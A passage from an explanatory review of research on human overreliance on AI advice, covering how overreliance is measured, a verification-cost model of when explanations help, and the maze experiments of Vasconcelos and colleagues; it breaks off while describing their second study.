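# Verification cost and when explanations reduce overreliance on AI

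## Overreliance and the puzzle of explanations that do not help

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. For example, a doctor may accept a mistaken prediction about which patients will soon be back in hospital, or a judge deciding on bail may accept a mistaken estimate of a defendant's risk. In most experiments, explanations have not reduced overreliance, although many researchers hoped that people who could see the grounds for an answer would notice when those grounds were bad. One account of this failure is based on verification cost, which is the effort, time or money needed to check an answer. On this account, people weigh the work of checking against what they stand to gain from it, and an explanation reduces overreliance only when it lowers verification cost enough to make checking worthwhile.

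### The setting and its measures

Most experiments on overreliance use a similar design. A person sees a case, such as a hotel review or a loan application, with an AI's answer and sometimes an explanation, and then makes the final decision. An explanation is anything shown with the answer to support it, such as highlighted words, a marked path, a written argument, or a quoted source. A comparison group, in the prediction-only condition, sees the answer without the explanation.

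Someone who accepts the answer without checking it is deferring. Checking, or verification, means working out whether the answer is correct, with or without help from the explanation. Experimenters can seldom observe which of these went on in a participant's head. They see only whether the final decision matches the AI's answer, and they build their measures from that. Here are invented counts for 100 decisions in a task with two possible answers:

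| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| AI is wrong | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

Overreliance is the share of wrong AI answers that the person accepts, here 9 out of 20, or 45%. Underreliance is the share of right AI answers that the person rejects, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so the person and the AI together get 72 + 11 = 83 cases right. The AI alone gets 80. If the person alone would have got 78, the pair does better than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance. If the person alone would have got 85, the pair does worse than the person would alone.

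The overreliance rate is calculated over the 20 wrong answers, not all 100, because accepting a right answer tells us little about whether someone checked it. People who check carefully and people who never check both accept right answers. Someone who deferred on all 100 cases would show no underreliance and reach a respectable 80% accuracy, so their overreliance would be visible only in the 20 wrong answers.

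Guessing inflates measured overreliance, because a person who picks at random will sometimes choose the AI's wrong answer. In a task with *k* options, the probability of this is 1/*k*, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. Suppose that when the AI is wrong, 20% of people defer to it, 40% guess and 40% work out the right answer. Measured overreliance is then 20 + 20 = 40% in a two-choice task and 20 + 10 = 30% in a four-choice task, though the same share of people deferred. For this reason, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave the mazes in their experiments four possible exits.

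A person can also make the same mistake as the AI independently. Some researchers therefore ask for a first answer before they reveal the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only when the person started out right and switched to the AI's wrong answer, and it infers nothing about reliance when the first answer already agreed with the AI's. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten score only final decisions against the AI's answers, ten score the change from first answer to last, and two use a third scheme. The percentages that different papers report as overreliance are therefore often not comparable.

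### When accepting a wrong answer is reasonable

Even an accurate count of the AI errors a person accepted does not show whether accepting them was unreasonable. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish two standards that the literature tends to conflate. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate when the person accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate when the person accepts the AI's answer if the AI can be expected to do better than the person, and rejects it otherwise.

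Their example is a person who has been right 60% of the time and an AI that has been right 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure of a case should take the AI's answer. If that answer turns out to be wrong, the decision counts as overreliance under the outcome-graded standard but not under the strategy-graded one. Such an AI errs about once in 100,000 cases. Someone who deferred on all of them would have an overreliance rate of 100%, computed from the single case the AI got wrong, despite following about the best policy available to a person with that record. Fok and Weld also imagine two loan applications with identical details and identical AI advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, relying on the AI was appropriate for one application and inappropriate for the other, although nobody could have told them apart.

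The outcome standard can also make people look better than they are. Suppose an AI is right only 10% of the time on an image task with 1,000 categories, but anyone can check its answers perfectly. Avery is 80% accurate alone, and Blake is 50% accurate alone. Both accept the AI's answer when it is right and otherwise solve the case themselves, so Avery's accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Both have near-perfect reliance when it is graded by outcomes.

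Fok and Weld prefer the strategy-graded standard, but applying it requires deciding what the expectation is based on. If it is based only on past accuracy, the best policy is to always follow whichever party has the better record, which can never produce complementary performance. For that, the person has to know something about the particular case, as an experienced photographer knows that automatic exposure goes wrong in snow. An explanation is supposed to supply this knowledge. To test whether it does, an experimenter needs a person and an AI of roughly equal accuracy, so that always deferring to one of them isn't already sensible.

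### The experiment that sharpened the puzzle

Early results on explanations looked encouraging because people who saw an AI's answer with an explanation did better than people alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone did better still in those studies. In one study of fake hotel reviews, accuracy was 51.1% for people alone, 74.6% for people with the AI, and 87.0% for the AI alone. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them defer to it more will raise their score, whether or not they have understood the explanation.

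Bansal and colleagues chose test items on which the AI's accuracy would be close to their participants' accuracy. The items were two sets of reviews, which participants labeled as positive or negative, and a set of logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

| Task | Options | Items | People alone (pilot) | AI alone | Wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
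| Beer reviews | 2 | 50 | 87% | 84% | 8 |
| Book reviews | 2 | 50 | 85% | 84% | 8 |
| LSAT questions | 4 | 20 | 67% | 65% | 7 |

They recruited 1,626 crowd workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. One group worked alone. A second saw the AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, a stronger baseline than the answer alone. The other groups also saw explanations. Some explanations supported only the AI's top answer, and others supported its top two. An adaptive version explained the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low. For the reviews, software highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, and in one condition a researcher picked out convincing phrases by hand. For the LSAT, a researcher condensed the explanations in a preparation book to two sentences at most and wrote arguments in the same tone for the wrong options.

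The pay gave workers some reason to try. For the reviews, they earned 5 cents per correct decision, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% and a dollar for accuracy above 95%. A worker who accepted every AI answer would earn $2.10 from the main task, and one who got 46 of the 50 right would earn $2.80.

Every group with AI help achieved complementary performance, meaning it was more accurate than either the AI or people alone. On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, against 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. Bansal and colleagues found no significant further gain from explanations. With highlights for the AI's favoured answer, accuracy on the beer reviews was 88%, not significantly different from 89% (p = .24), and the results were similar for the books and the LSAT. Neither adaptive explanations nor hand-picked phrases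 helped significantly, so poor highlighting by the software is unlikely to be the only reason explanations did not help.

The average combined two opposing effects. Explaining the AI's favoured answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the LSAT it lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, because people had become more likely to accept the answer in either case. On the book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy on the AI's errors by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those errors were obvious to most people, who may then have learned to discount the AI. The wrong-answer results come from eight reviews in each set and seven LSAT questions, the same ones for every participant, so a few unusually obvious or convincing errors could shift them in either direction. The null result for overall accuracy is better supported.

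Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, later reanalysed the LSAT data by comparing participants with an ideal decision-maker who sees both the person's own answer and the AI's and always picks the one more likely to be right. Participants followed the AI more often than this ideal would, but the excess lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of their shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. Their main benchmark is generous because they fitted it to the same data they used it to evaluate, but a more cautious version led them to the same conclusions. If they are right, making people more sceptical of the AI in general would have helped little. Participants needed a way to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, which the explanations had failed to provide.

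The pattern has held up fairly well. Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations. In 21 of them, the person and the AI together failed to beat the better of the two alone. In three more they succeeded, but they also did so without explanations. The remaining five, including the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, were successes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the effect on acceptance did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice (p = .387). The gains could therefore come from a small general rise in acceptance, which improves average reliance whenever the AI is right more often than not.

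### Bias or choice

One interpretation of these results is that overreliance comes from a cognitive bias. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) draw on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, effortful thinking. They argue that people rarely examine the content of each explanation and instead rely on a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of explanations improves. Anchoring may add to this, since people lean heavily on the first information they receive. Bansal and colleagues showed participants the AI's answer before they had tried the problem, and conceded that this made independent reasoning almost impossible. If this interpretation is right, interrupting fast thinking should help, and Buçinca and colleagues did reduce overreliance with interface steps designed to do so.

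Evidence is mixed on whether the mere presence of an explanation raises trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), participants reported more trust in a system that gave explanations, and the format (picture, rules or prose) made no significant difference. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations did not raise reported trust in any condition, and they lowered it for the most accurate system. Both studies measured trust by questionnaire. As Raees and Papangelis stress, stated trust is a poor guide to whether a person will accept a particular wrong answer.

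The other reading treats overreliance as a choice that depends on the effort and rewards involved. Vasconcelos and colleagues observe that people do not always defer to automation, and that few would send an automatic reply to an important email from their boss. They think earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking one took about as much work as doing the task. Judging whether a review is positive is easy without help, and following an argument about an LSAT question is roughly as hard as answering it. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos compared the hard case to a professor who does something complicated and then explains it in a complicated way. Some reports from Bansal and colleagues' participants fit this account. About 17% of those on the review tasks said they had used explanations to validate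 the AI's decisions, against 2% of those on the LSAT task, and Bansal and colleagues themselves suggested that checking took more effort on the LSAT.

The two readings overlap. Buçinca and colleagues also appeal to people's dislike of mental effort, and Vasconcelos and colleagues allow that people may weigh costs and benefits unconsciously, so asking participants whether they made a choice will do little to show which reading is right. The readings differ on what should happen when an experimenter changes the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation or the reward for a right answer. Overreliance should change with each of these if it is a choice, but stay mostly the same if it is a fixed bias.

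In Bansal's results on the beer reviews and the LSAT, people did worse on the AI's errors when they had an explanation than when they had only the confidence figure. This is a problem for the choice reading, because an explanation that doesn't make checking easier should leave people accepting wrong answers as often as they did without it. The choice reading can explain the result if the explanation also makes people think the AI is more likely to be right, because they would then expect to gain less from checking. But that relies on the central claim of the bias reading, that people take an explanation as a sign of competence whatever it contains.

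## The choice between deferring, checking and solving the task alone

Psychologists studied how people ration mental effort in many kinds of decisions long before AI systems explained their answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues used that research to work out when an explanation should reduce overreliance and when it should make no difference. Most of their argument can be expressed in simple arithmetic, which also helps explain some results they do not discuss, such as why people may check an AI less as it improves.

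### Research on effort and decision aids

In the 1980s and 1990s, the decision researchers John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson studied how people choose between options with many features, such as flats that differ in rent, size and distance from work. A thorough strategy is to weigh every feature of every flat. An easier one is to drop every flat above a certain rent without considering its other features. The researchers estimated the effort of each strategy by counting its elementary steps, such as reading a figure or comparing two figures. They argued that people choose a strategy by trading off effort against accuracy.

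Wouter Kool and Matthew Botvinick later described mental effort as a kind of labour. Given two tasks with the same pay, people tend to choose the one that demands less thought, but they will do the harder one if it pays enough. Peter Todd and Izak Benbasat applied similar ideas to computer-based decision aids. When an aid made a thorough strategy easy, people used that strategy more. Otherwise they tended to use the aid to save effort, and their decisions did not become much more accurate.

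Research on automation has studied the same behaviour as *automation bias*, the use of a computer's advice as a substitute for looking at the evidence. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, operators become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. Checking the automation takes time away from those other tasks. But a doctor who is only writing prescriptions may also fail to check, possibly because of how many facts the doctor must look up and compare to tell whether the computer is right.

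*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) directly measured how much people checked a computer's advice, which few studies of AI explanations do. In the experiment, 120 medical students near the end of their degrees prescribed drugs for fictional patients. One drug on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient. The students could open a drug reference at any time, and they knew that the computer's alerts could be wrong. In some scenarios, the computer missed the dangerous drug and flagged a harmless one. Fewer students then looked up the dangerous drug than when there were no alerts. In scenarios where students opened the reference, they spent about 34% of their time reading it when there were no alerts, 27% when the alerts were incorrect and 18% when they were correct. An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that students who missed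 errors had experienced less mental load than those who caught them, so overload probably doesn't explain the missed errors.

Students were about as likely to open the reference that mattered when they had eight drugs to prescribe as when they had three. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the main report of the experiment, found that complexity also had no impact on the errors students made by over-relying on the computer. An account based on verification cost might have predicted a difference in both. Students did spend a smaller share of their time reading references in the harder scenarios, about 20% against 34% in the easier ones. The experiment is a weak test of what happens when each check takes more effort, because the longer list gave students more references to read but made no single reference harder to use.

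### The framework and its five predictions

Vasconcelos and colleagues distinguish two broad strategies. A person can rely on the AI, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task, either by solving it alone or by checking the AI's answer, with the help of an explanation if there is one. Each strategy has a *subjective utility*, the value a person puts on it after weighing costs such as effort and time against benefits such as money or professional success. People also tend to settle for a result that is good enough instead of looking for the best one.

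Costs and benefits vary from person to person, so the framework concerns tendencies across many people. If something makes one strategy cheaper or more rewarding than the others, more people should use it. Vasconcelos and colleagues draw five predictions from this:

1. The harder the task, the more an explanation reduces overreliance compared with the AI's answer alone.
2. The easier an explanation is to understand, the lower overreliance will be.
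3. The more money a person earns for a correct answer, the lower overreliance will be.
4. The harder the task, the more people will value an explanation.
5. The easier the explanation is to understand, the more people will value the AI that provides it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested all five predictions with mazes and found support for each, although explanations reduced overreliance only in the hardest mazes. The framework leaves out trust and the pleasure some people take in a task. They do not claim that it extends to high-stakes decisions, open-ended writing or questions without a correct answer.

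The framework is hard to test because nobody can observe these costs directly. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute the null results of Bansal and colleagues to two causes: the review task was easy, and the explanations for the LSAT questions were hard. Almost any null result can be explained by one or the other. To test the framework, an experimenter has to change one of the costs deliberately and predict the result beforehand.

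### A model of the choice

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in words and give no equations for the choice. The model below is a reconstruction of their argument, with assumptions and numbers that are not theirs. It uses five quantities:

- *p* is the AI's accuracy.
- *q* is the person's accuracy when working alone, which the model assumes is the same on the cases the AI gets wrong.
- *B* is the reward for a right final answer. A wrong answer earns nothing.
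- *s* is the cost of solving the task alone.
- *v* is the cost of a perfect check, which always shows whether the AI's answer is right but does not supply the right answer.

Effort and reward have to be in the same unit. If the reward is in cents, *s* = 20 means that the person would give up 20 cents to avoid the work of solving the task. The average payoffs per case are then:

| Strategy | Payoff |
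|---|---|
| Defer | *pB* |
| Solve alone | *qB* − *s* |
| Check, then solve the cases found wrong | *pB* + (1 − *p*)(*qB* − *s*) − *v* |

Someone who checks loses *v* every time. In a share *p* of cases the AI's answer is right and the person gains *B*. In the rest, the person has to solve the task, which is worth *qB* − *s*.

Comparing the payoffs gives two conditions. Checking beats deferring when

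*v* < (1 − *p*)(*qB* − *s*).

The right-hand side is the chance that the AI is wrong, multiplied by what the person gains from finding that out. Checking beats solving alone when

*v* < *p*[(1 − *q*)*B* + *s*].

The right-hand side is the chance that the AI is right, multiplied by the benefit of a right answer. A right answer saves the work of solving the task and removes the risk of getting it wrong alone.

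Suppose that a right answer earns 50 cents, the AI is right 80% of the time, the person alone is right 90% of the time, and an explanation allows a perfect check at a cost of 3 cents. Suppose also that without the explanation, the person can check the answer only by solving the task. The person can then either defer or solve the task alone, and an explanation adds checking as a third option.

| Cost of solving (*s*) | Defer | Solve alone | Check | Best without explanation | Best with explanation |
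|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 42 | 45.4 | Solve alone | Check |
| 20 | 40 | 25 | 42 | Defer | Check |
| 46 | 40 | −1 | 36.8 | Defer | Defer |

When solving costs 3 cents, checking takes slightly more work than solving alone (3.6 cents on average) but raises accuracy from 90% to 98%. The explanation hardly affects overreliance, because without it people would solve the task themselves and rarely end up with the AI's wrong answer. When solving costs 20 cents, they would defer without the explanation and check with it, so overreliance falls from 100% to zero. At 46 cents, they defer either way. They could easily find an error, but solving the task afterwards would cost more than the expected reward.

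With these numbers, the explanation leads people to check instead of defer only when solving the task costs between 5 and 30 cents. Below 5 cents, people who have no explanation solve the task themselves, and above 30 cents, finding an error is no longer worthwhile.

If the explanation is as hard to follow as the task is to solve (*v* = *s*), the band is much narrower, running only from 5 to 7.5 cents. Vasconcelos and colleagues think the two costs were roughly equal in earlier experiments. If so, an experimenter who chose a task without considering these costs would probably have missed such a narrow band.

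The upper limit of 30 cents depends on what a person can do after finding an error. In a maze with four exits, someone who has ruled out the AI's exit can guess among the other three at no cost, and that guess is worth about 16.7 cents on average. A check is then worth up to 0.2 × 16.7 = 3.3 cents however hard the maze is, so a 3-cent check would be worthwhile even at *s* = 46. In a two-choice task, finding an error reveals the right answer, so a check is worth up to 10 cents. The limit therefore matters most for work such as debugging a program, where most of the job remains after someone finds that something is wrong.

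The assumption about *q* probably overstates the value of checking, because the AI may err on cases that people also find hard. If the person could solve only 60% of the cases the AI gets wrong, then at *s* = 20 finding an error would be worth 10 cents instead of 25. Checking would then be worthwhile only if it cost at most 2 cents, so the person would defer even with the explanation.

The model also makes each person's behaviour all or nothing. In a real group, people differ in skill and in how much they dislike effort, so some will check and others defer, and average behaviour will shift gradually as the effort required changes.

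Most of the five predictions follow from the model, with some limits. Making the explanation easier lowers *v*, which can only encourage checking. Raising the reward increases the gain from finding an error. For example, at *s* = 46, a one-dollar reward would make a check worth up to 8.8 cents, and people would check. A penalty for wrong answers has a similar effect, because the gain depends on the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong answer.

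The prediction that people value explanations more in harder tasks holds only up to a point. With the original numbers, the explanation adds 3.4 cents to the person's payoff at *s* = 3, 5 cents at *s* = 5, and only 2 cents at *s* = 20. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue for the prediction by comparing using an explanation with doing the task alone, and on that comparison the explanation's value keeps rising with difficulty. But the explanation adds little for someone who would otherwise defer.

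### Why people may check a better AI less

The value of a check is proportional to the AI's error rate. At *s* = 20, finding an error is worth 25 cents, so a person should pay at most 25 × (1 − *p*) cents for a check. The next table shows what happens as the AI improves while a check still costs 3 cents.

| AI accuracy | Most a check can cost | Person's choice | Accuracy of final decisions | Person's payoff |
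|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | Check | 98% | 42 |
| 85% | 3.75 | Check | 98.5% | 43.25 |
| 90% | 2.5 | Defer | 90% | 45 |
| 98% | 0.5 | Defer | 98% | 49 |

As the AI's accuracy rises from 85% to 90%, the person stops checking and the accuracy of the final decisions drops by 8.5 points. The person is still better off, because they value the effort saved more than the rewards lost. The AI has to reach 98% accuracy before decisions are as accurate as they were when it was 80% accurate and the person checked everything. To keep the person checking at 98%, an explanation would have to cut the cost of a check to under half a cent.

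An overreliance rate alone doesn't show how many wrong decisions people make. Someone who accepts every answer has a rate of 100% whether the AI is right 90% or 98% of the time, but makes five times as many wrong decisions with the less accurate AI.

People make mistakes when they check, which further reduces the value of checking. In the prescribing experiment, 35% of students without decision support and 46% of those with incorrect support missed the dangerous drug despite opening the reference that would have revealed the problem. Among students who opened a reference that contradicted a false alert, about 46% still acted on the alert.

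Suppose a check catches only 60% of the AI's errors and makes the person reject 10% of its right answers. At *p* = 0.8 and *s* = 20, the errors caught are worth 0.2 × 0.6 × 25 = 3 cents per case. The right answers rejected cost 0.8 × 0.1 × 25 = 2 cents, because the person has to solve those cases and sometimes gets them wrong. The check is therefore worth 1 cent, against 5 cents for a perfect one. If the AI is right more than about 86% of the time, such a check would do more harm than good even if it cost nothing. An explanation that makes people suspicious of answers in general can therefore leave them worse off than if they had deferred.

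People also act on their beliefs about the AI's accuracy, which may be wrong. We can therefore use the model to calculate how an explanation might lead people to accept more of the AI's errors, as some explanations did in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. Suppose checking an answer costs 4 cents with or without an explanation. A person who believes the AI is 80% accurate will check, because a check is worth up to 5 cents. If seeing an explanation raises the believed accuracy to 90%, a check is worth only 2.5 cents, so the person defers and overreliance rises.

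### A formal model of workers and their employers

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse a similar choice for a worker whose employer also gains or loses from the result. The worker decides how often to delegate a task to an AI and how much effort to put into checking its output. More effort catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort catches fewer than the one before and is more burdensome. When the worker finds an error, they redo the whole task. In this model, checking never leads the worker to reject a right answer, so the model has the same optimistic bias as the simple model with a perfect check.

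Workers in the model differ in how much effort the task takes them and how reliably they catch errors for a given amount of effort. Huang and colleagues prove that every worker's best choice is to do all the work by hand, delegate all of it without checking, or delegate all of it and check. This is because, under their assumptions, each additional task a worker delegates brings the same gain or loss as the last. A tiny difference in ability can therefore lead one worker to do everything by hand and another to delegate everything to the AI.

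Their worked example shows how this can hurt the employer. The worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, and a failure costs them 6 and 12. The employer also bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort.

By their formulas, a worker who is bad at catching errors and for whom the task requires effort of 1.5 will delegate it unchecked, because delegating is worth 3.1 to the worker and doing it by hand is worth 3.0. The employer's payoff then falls from 7.05 to 4.9. If the task required effort of 1.3 instead, the worker would do it by hand and the employer would get 7.11, so a reduction of 0.2 in effort would raise the employer's payoff by more than 2.

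A more accurate AI can lower the employer's payoff here too. If the task takes the same poor checker 1.0 units of effort, the worker does it by hand when the AI is right 65% of the time. When the AI improves to 70%, the worker starts to delegate, and the employer's payoff drops from 7.2 to 6.2. Better checking skills can also lower the payoff, since they may lead a worker to delegate before those skills are good enough to make up for the AI's lower accuracy. Huang and colleagues report that the general pattern holds under many changes to their assumptions, including when workers overestimate the AI, which increases unchecked delegation.

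It is less certain that the shifts are sudden. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the amount of delegation, some workers delegate part of their work and the transition becomes smoother. They also say they chose the numbers in the example to make the effects visible, so we cannot use the example to judge how common these losses are.

Huang and colleagues give one illustration with real data, in which clinicians diagnosed the same cases with and without an AI. Across 38 cases, the clinician they selected matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, a difference of two cases. The clinician spent about a third less time with the AI. The experiment supplied the AI's output, so the clinician had not chosen to use it. They present this as a way to estimate the quantities in their model and do not claim that it confirms the theory.

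### When someone else bears the error

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people may rely less on AI in high-stakes work because a right answer is worth more there. In the model, however, only the stakes for the person making the decision affect whether that person checks. If a judge accepts a wrong estimate of a defendant's risk, it is the defendant who may go to jail. The judge still has reasons to check, such as professional pride, concern for the defendant and fear of an appeal, but they may not add up to what the defendant stands to lose.

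Deferring can be rational for the person using the AI even when it costs other people more than it saves that person. Take the person from the earlier table who works with a 90% accurate AI, with *s* = 20 and a check that costs 3 cents. Checking brings this person 2.5 cents, half a cent less than it costs, so deferring is the rational choice. But if each wrong final decision costs someone else a dollar, checking would spare others 9 cents per case on average, because the person would catch and correct errors in 9% of cases.

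Deferring is rational for the person but bad overall whenever a check costs more than it is worth to them but less than it is worth to everyone affected, which in this example means between 2.5 and 11.5 cents. If errors don't harm anyone else, this range disappears, and pressing the person to check would waste their time.

An employer could close the gap by paying more for right answers. The reward would have to rise from 50 cents to about 56, which would cost roughly 5.5 cents per case because the employer pays the increase on nearly every decision. Paying for the check would cost only a little over half a cent per case, but the employer would need to see that the check had taken place. Huang and colleagues examine paying for checks and find that more workers check what they delegate and employers have fewer losses. However, the prescribing students' errors suggest that a person can open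 a source without reading it properly, so paying people to open it would not ensure a careful check.

Sometimes a firm checks the answer before it reaches the user. In *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025) model firms that buy answers from AI developers, choose how much to verify them and resell them. Users cannot see how much a firm has verified, but they leave for good after receiving a fabricated answer. Firms that care only about today's sale do no verification. Firms that value future sales do some, and they do more when a larger share of their users would be badly harmed by an error. Iyidogan and Ozkes therefore expect services for law and medicine to be more carefully verified and more expensive. However, their model assumes that users always notice when an answer they received was fabricated. Users who never discover an error will keep paying the firm, which will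 then have less reason to verify its answers.

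## Maze experiments on task difficulty and explanation difficulty

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their framework with mazes because they needed a task in which they could change the effort of solving and the effort of checking by different amounts. Questions about a text or photographs of food gave them too little control over difficulty. In three of their five studies, they varied the difficulty of the maze or of the explanation.

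### The maze task

Each participant saw a maze with a starting point and four exits, and had to choose the true exit. Easy mazes were 10×10 cells, medium ones 25×25 and hard ones 50×50. A simulated AI suggested an exit for every maze, and the researchers had fixed its answers in advance so that exactly 80% were right. In pilot studies, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time, so neither people nor the AI were clearly more reliable overall.

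The basic explanation was a red line from the starting point to the AI's exit. The line stayed within the open passages if the AI was right and crossed a wall if it was wrong, so anyone who traced it carefully could check the exit without searching for a route. A 50×50 maze has 25 times as many cells as a 10×10 one, and solving it can mean exploring many dead ends. Tracing a line also takes longer in a bigger maze, but the extra work should be much smaller. The framework depends on this growing gap between the effort of solving and the effort of checking.

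Before the experiments, six crowd workers tried the mazes without help. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept an easy maze only if all six solved it, and a medium or hard maze only if at least one failed. The pilot figure of 83.5% is an average over all three sizes, and the results probably differed widely between sizes. People working alone must have been much more accurate than the AI on easy mazes, and they may have been less accurate than it on hard ones. A bigger maze thus took more effort to solve, and that effort was less likely to produce a right answer.

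The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. They lived in the United States, spoke English as their first language and earned $4 for about 20 minutes. In these three studies, they earned nothing extra for a right answer, so those who checked must have had other reasons, such as wanting to do the job properly or liking puzzles. A few participants described the task as enjoyable.

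Participants first solved a few mazes alone and then practised with the AI, learning after each maze whether their answer was right. They got no feedback during the test, so that their opinion of the AI would stay stable. Participants in the easy and medium conditions did 30 test mazes, six with a wrong suggestion. Because each hard maze took longer, participants in the hard condition did 15, three with a wrong suggestion.

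Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to keep trust from affecting the results. They gave the AI no name, called its answers "suggestions" and did not state its accuracy. In their pilots, small changes to the interface, such as adding a progress bar or naming the AI, had altered the results. The size of the effects may therefore depend on interface details that have little to do with mazes or explanations.

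### Harder mazes

Study 1 had 340 participants. Half saw only the AI's suggestion and half also saw the red line. Within each half, 85 people did easy and medium mazes and 85 did hard ones. The estimates below are differences in overreliance between the two halves, and a positive number means less overreliance with the line.

| Mazes | Estimated difference | 95% interval | Overreliance without explanation | Overreliance with red line |
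|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.164 | −1.678 to 2.17 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Medium | 0.916 | −0.305 to 2.08 | 20% | 9% |
| Hard | 1.74 | 0.889 to 2.76 | 67% | 27% |

The estimates are almost certainly in log-odds, although the 2023 paper does not name the scale. *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop paper on the same data, also reports a conventional analysis with a logistic model, which works in log-odds. That model's estimate for hard mazes, 1.68, is close to the 1.74 of the main analysis. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which here are the chance of accepting a wrong answer divided by the chance of rejecting it. A difference of 1.74 means the odds were about 5.7 times as high without the line as with it, with an interval from 2.4 to 16 times.

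The percentages in the table are calculated from the coefficients of the workshop paper's logistic models and describe a typical participant on a typical maze. Raw averages would be closer to 50% because people and mazes vary, and 0.3% might correspond to an observed rate of a few percent. The medium row is based on reading a coefficient labelled "Hard Task" as referring to medium mazes, as its size suggests.

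Without an explanation, people accepted far more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones (a difference of 3.967, with an interval from 2.53 to 5.480). They accepted almost none in easy mazes, so the red line could hardly reduce that number. Vasconcelos and colleagues present the easy mazes as a replication of earlier experiments in which explanations made no difference. The easy mazes match those experiments only loosely, however, because people did accept some of the AI's errors on Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews, and explanations led them to accept more.

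Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a reduction in overreliance in medium mazes but did not find a clear one. They suggest that these mazes were still too easy. However, the interval runs from a small increase in overreliance to a reduction larger than their estimate for hard mazes, so the study does not establish whether the line helped.

The result for hard mazes is much firmer, but it is less certain that the benefit of an explanation grows with difficulty, as the framework predicts. Vasconcelos and colleagues analysed the hard mazes in a separate model and did not test whether the effect was larger there than in easy or medium mazes. A rough calculation from their intervals puts the effect in hard mazes, on the log-odds scale, 0.8 above the effect in medium mazes (interval −0.7 to 2.3) and 1.6 above the effect in easy mazes (−0.6 to 3.7). Both intervals include zero, so neither difference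 is clear.

The pattern is easier to see in percentage points. If we treat the rates without an explanation as exact, the line reduced overreliance by 22 to 55 points in hard mazes and by at most 17 points in medium ones. Percentage points are also more useful for deciding whether to provide explanations, because they show how many wrong answers people would stop accepting.

In an unplanned analysis, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that the line also made final answers in hard mazes more accurate. The AI was wrong in a fifth of the mazes, so a 40-point fall in overreliance could raise accuracy by at most 8 points. That gain would be smaller if people who rejected the AI's exit chose another wrong one.

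### People who enjoy thinking

If people weigh the effort when deciding whether to check, those who like effortful thinking should be more willing to check. Psychologists call this trait *need for cognition*. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured it by averaging people's ratings, from 1 to 5, of six statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". They expected the red line to make less difference to people with high scores, who might work through a maze even without it.

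There was no clear sign of this in hard mazes, where the estimate was 0.35, with an interval from −0.76 to 1.49. Based on the coefficients in the workshop paper, the line reduced overreliance from 85% to 37% for someone who scored 2, and from 60% to 24% for someone who scored 4. The smaller drop for the higher scorer is in the expected direction, but the interval also includes the opposite pattern.

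Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that hard mazes may be too difficult even for people who enjoy thinking, so nearly everyone relies on the AI. When they looked at medium mazes afterwards, the line highlighting the AI's path made less difference to people who scored higher on enjoyment of thinking. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, by contrast, high scorers gained more from explanations. Because enjoyment of thinking has no consistent effect on how much explanations help, these results so far give little support to the view that people choose whether to engage with an explanation.

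### Written directions

Study 2 used the same mazes but changed the explanation. Another 170 participants saw the AI's path as a step-by-step list of directions beside the maze, such as "left, up, right, up". The list contained the same information as the red line, including the step that went through a wall, but to find that step, participants had to keep track of their place in both the list and the maze.

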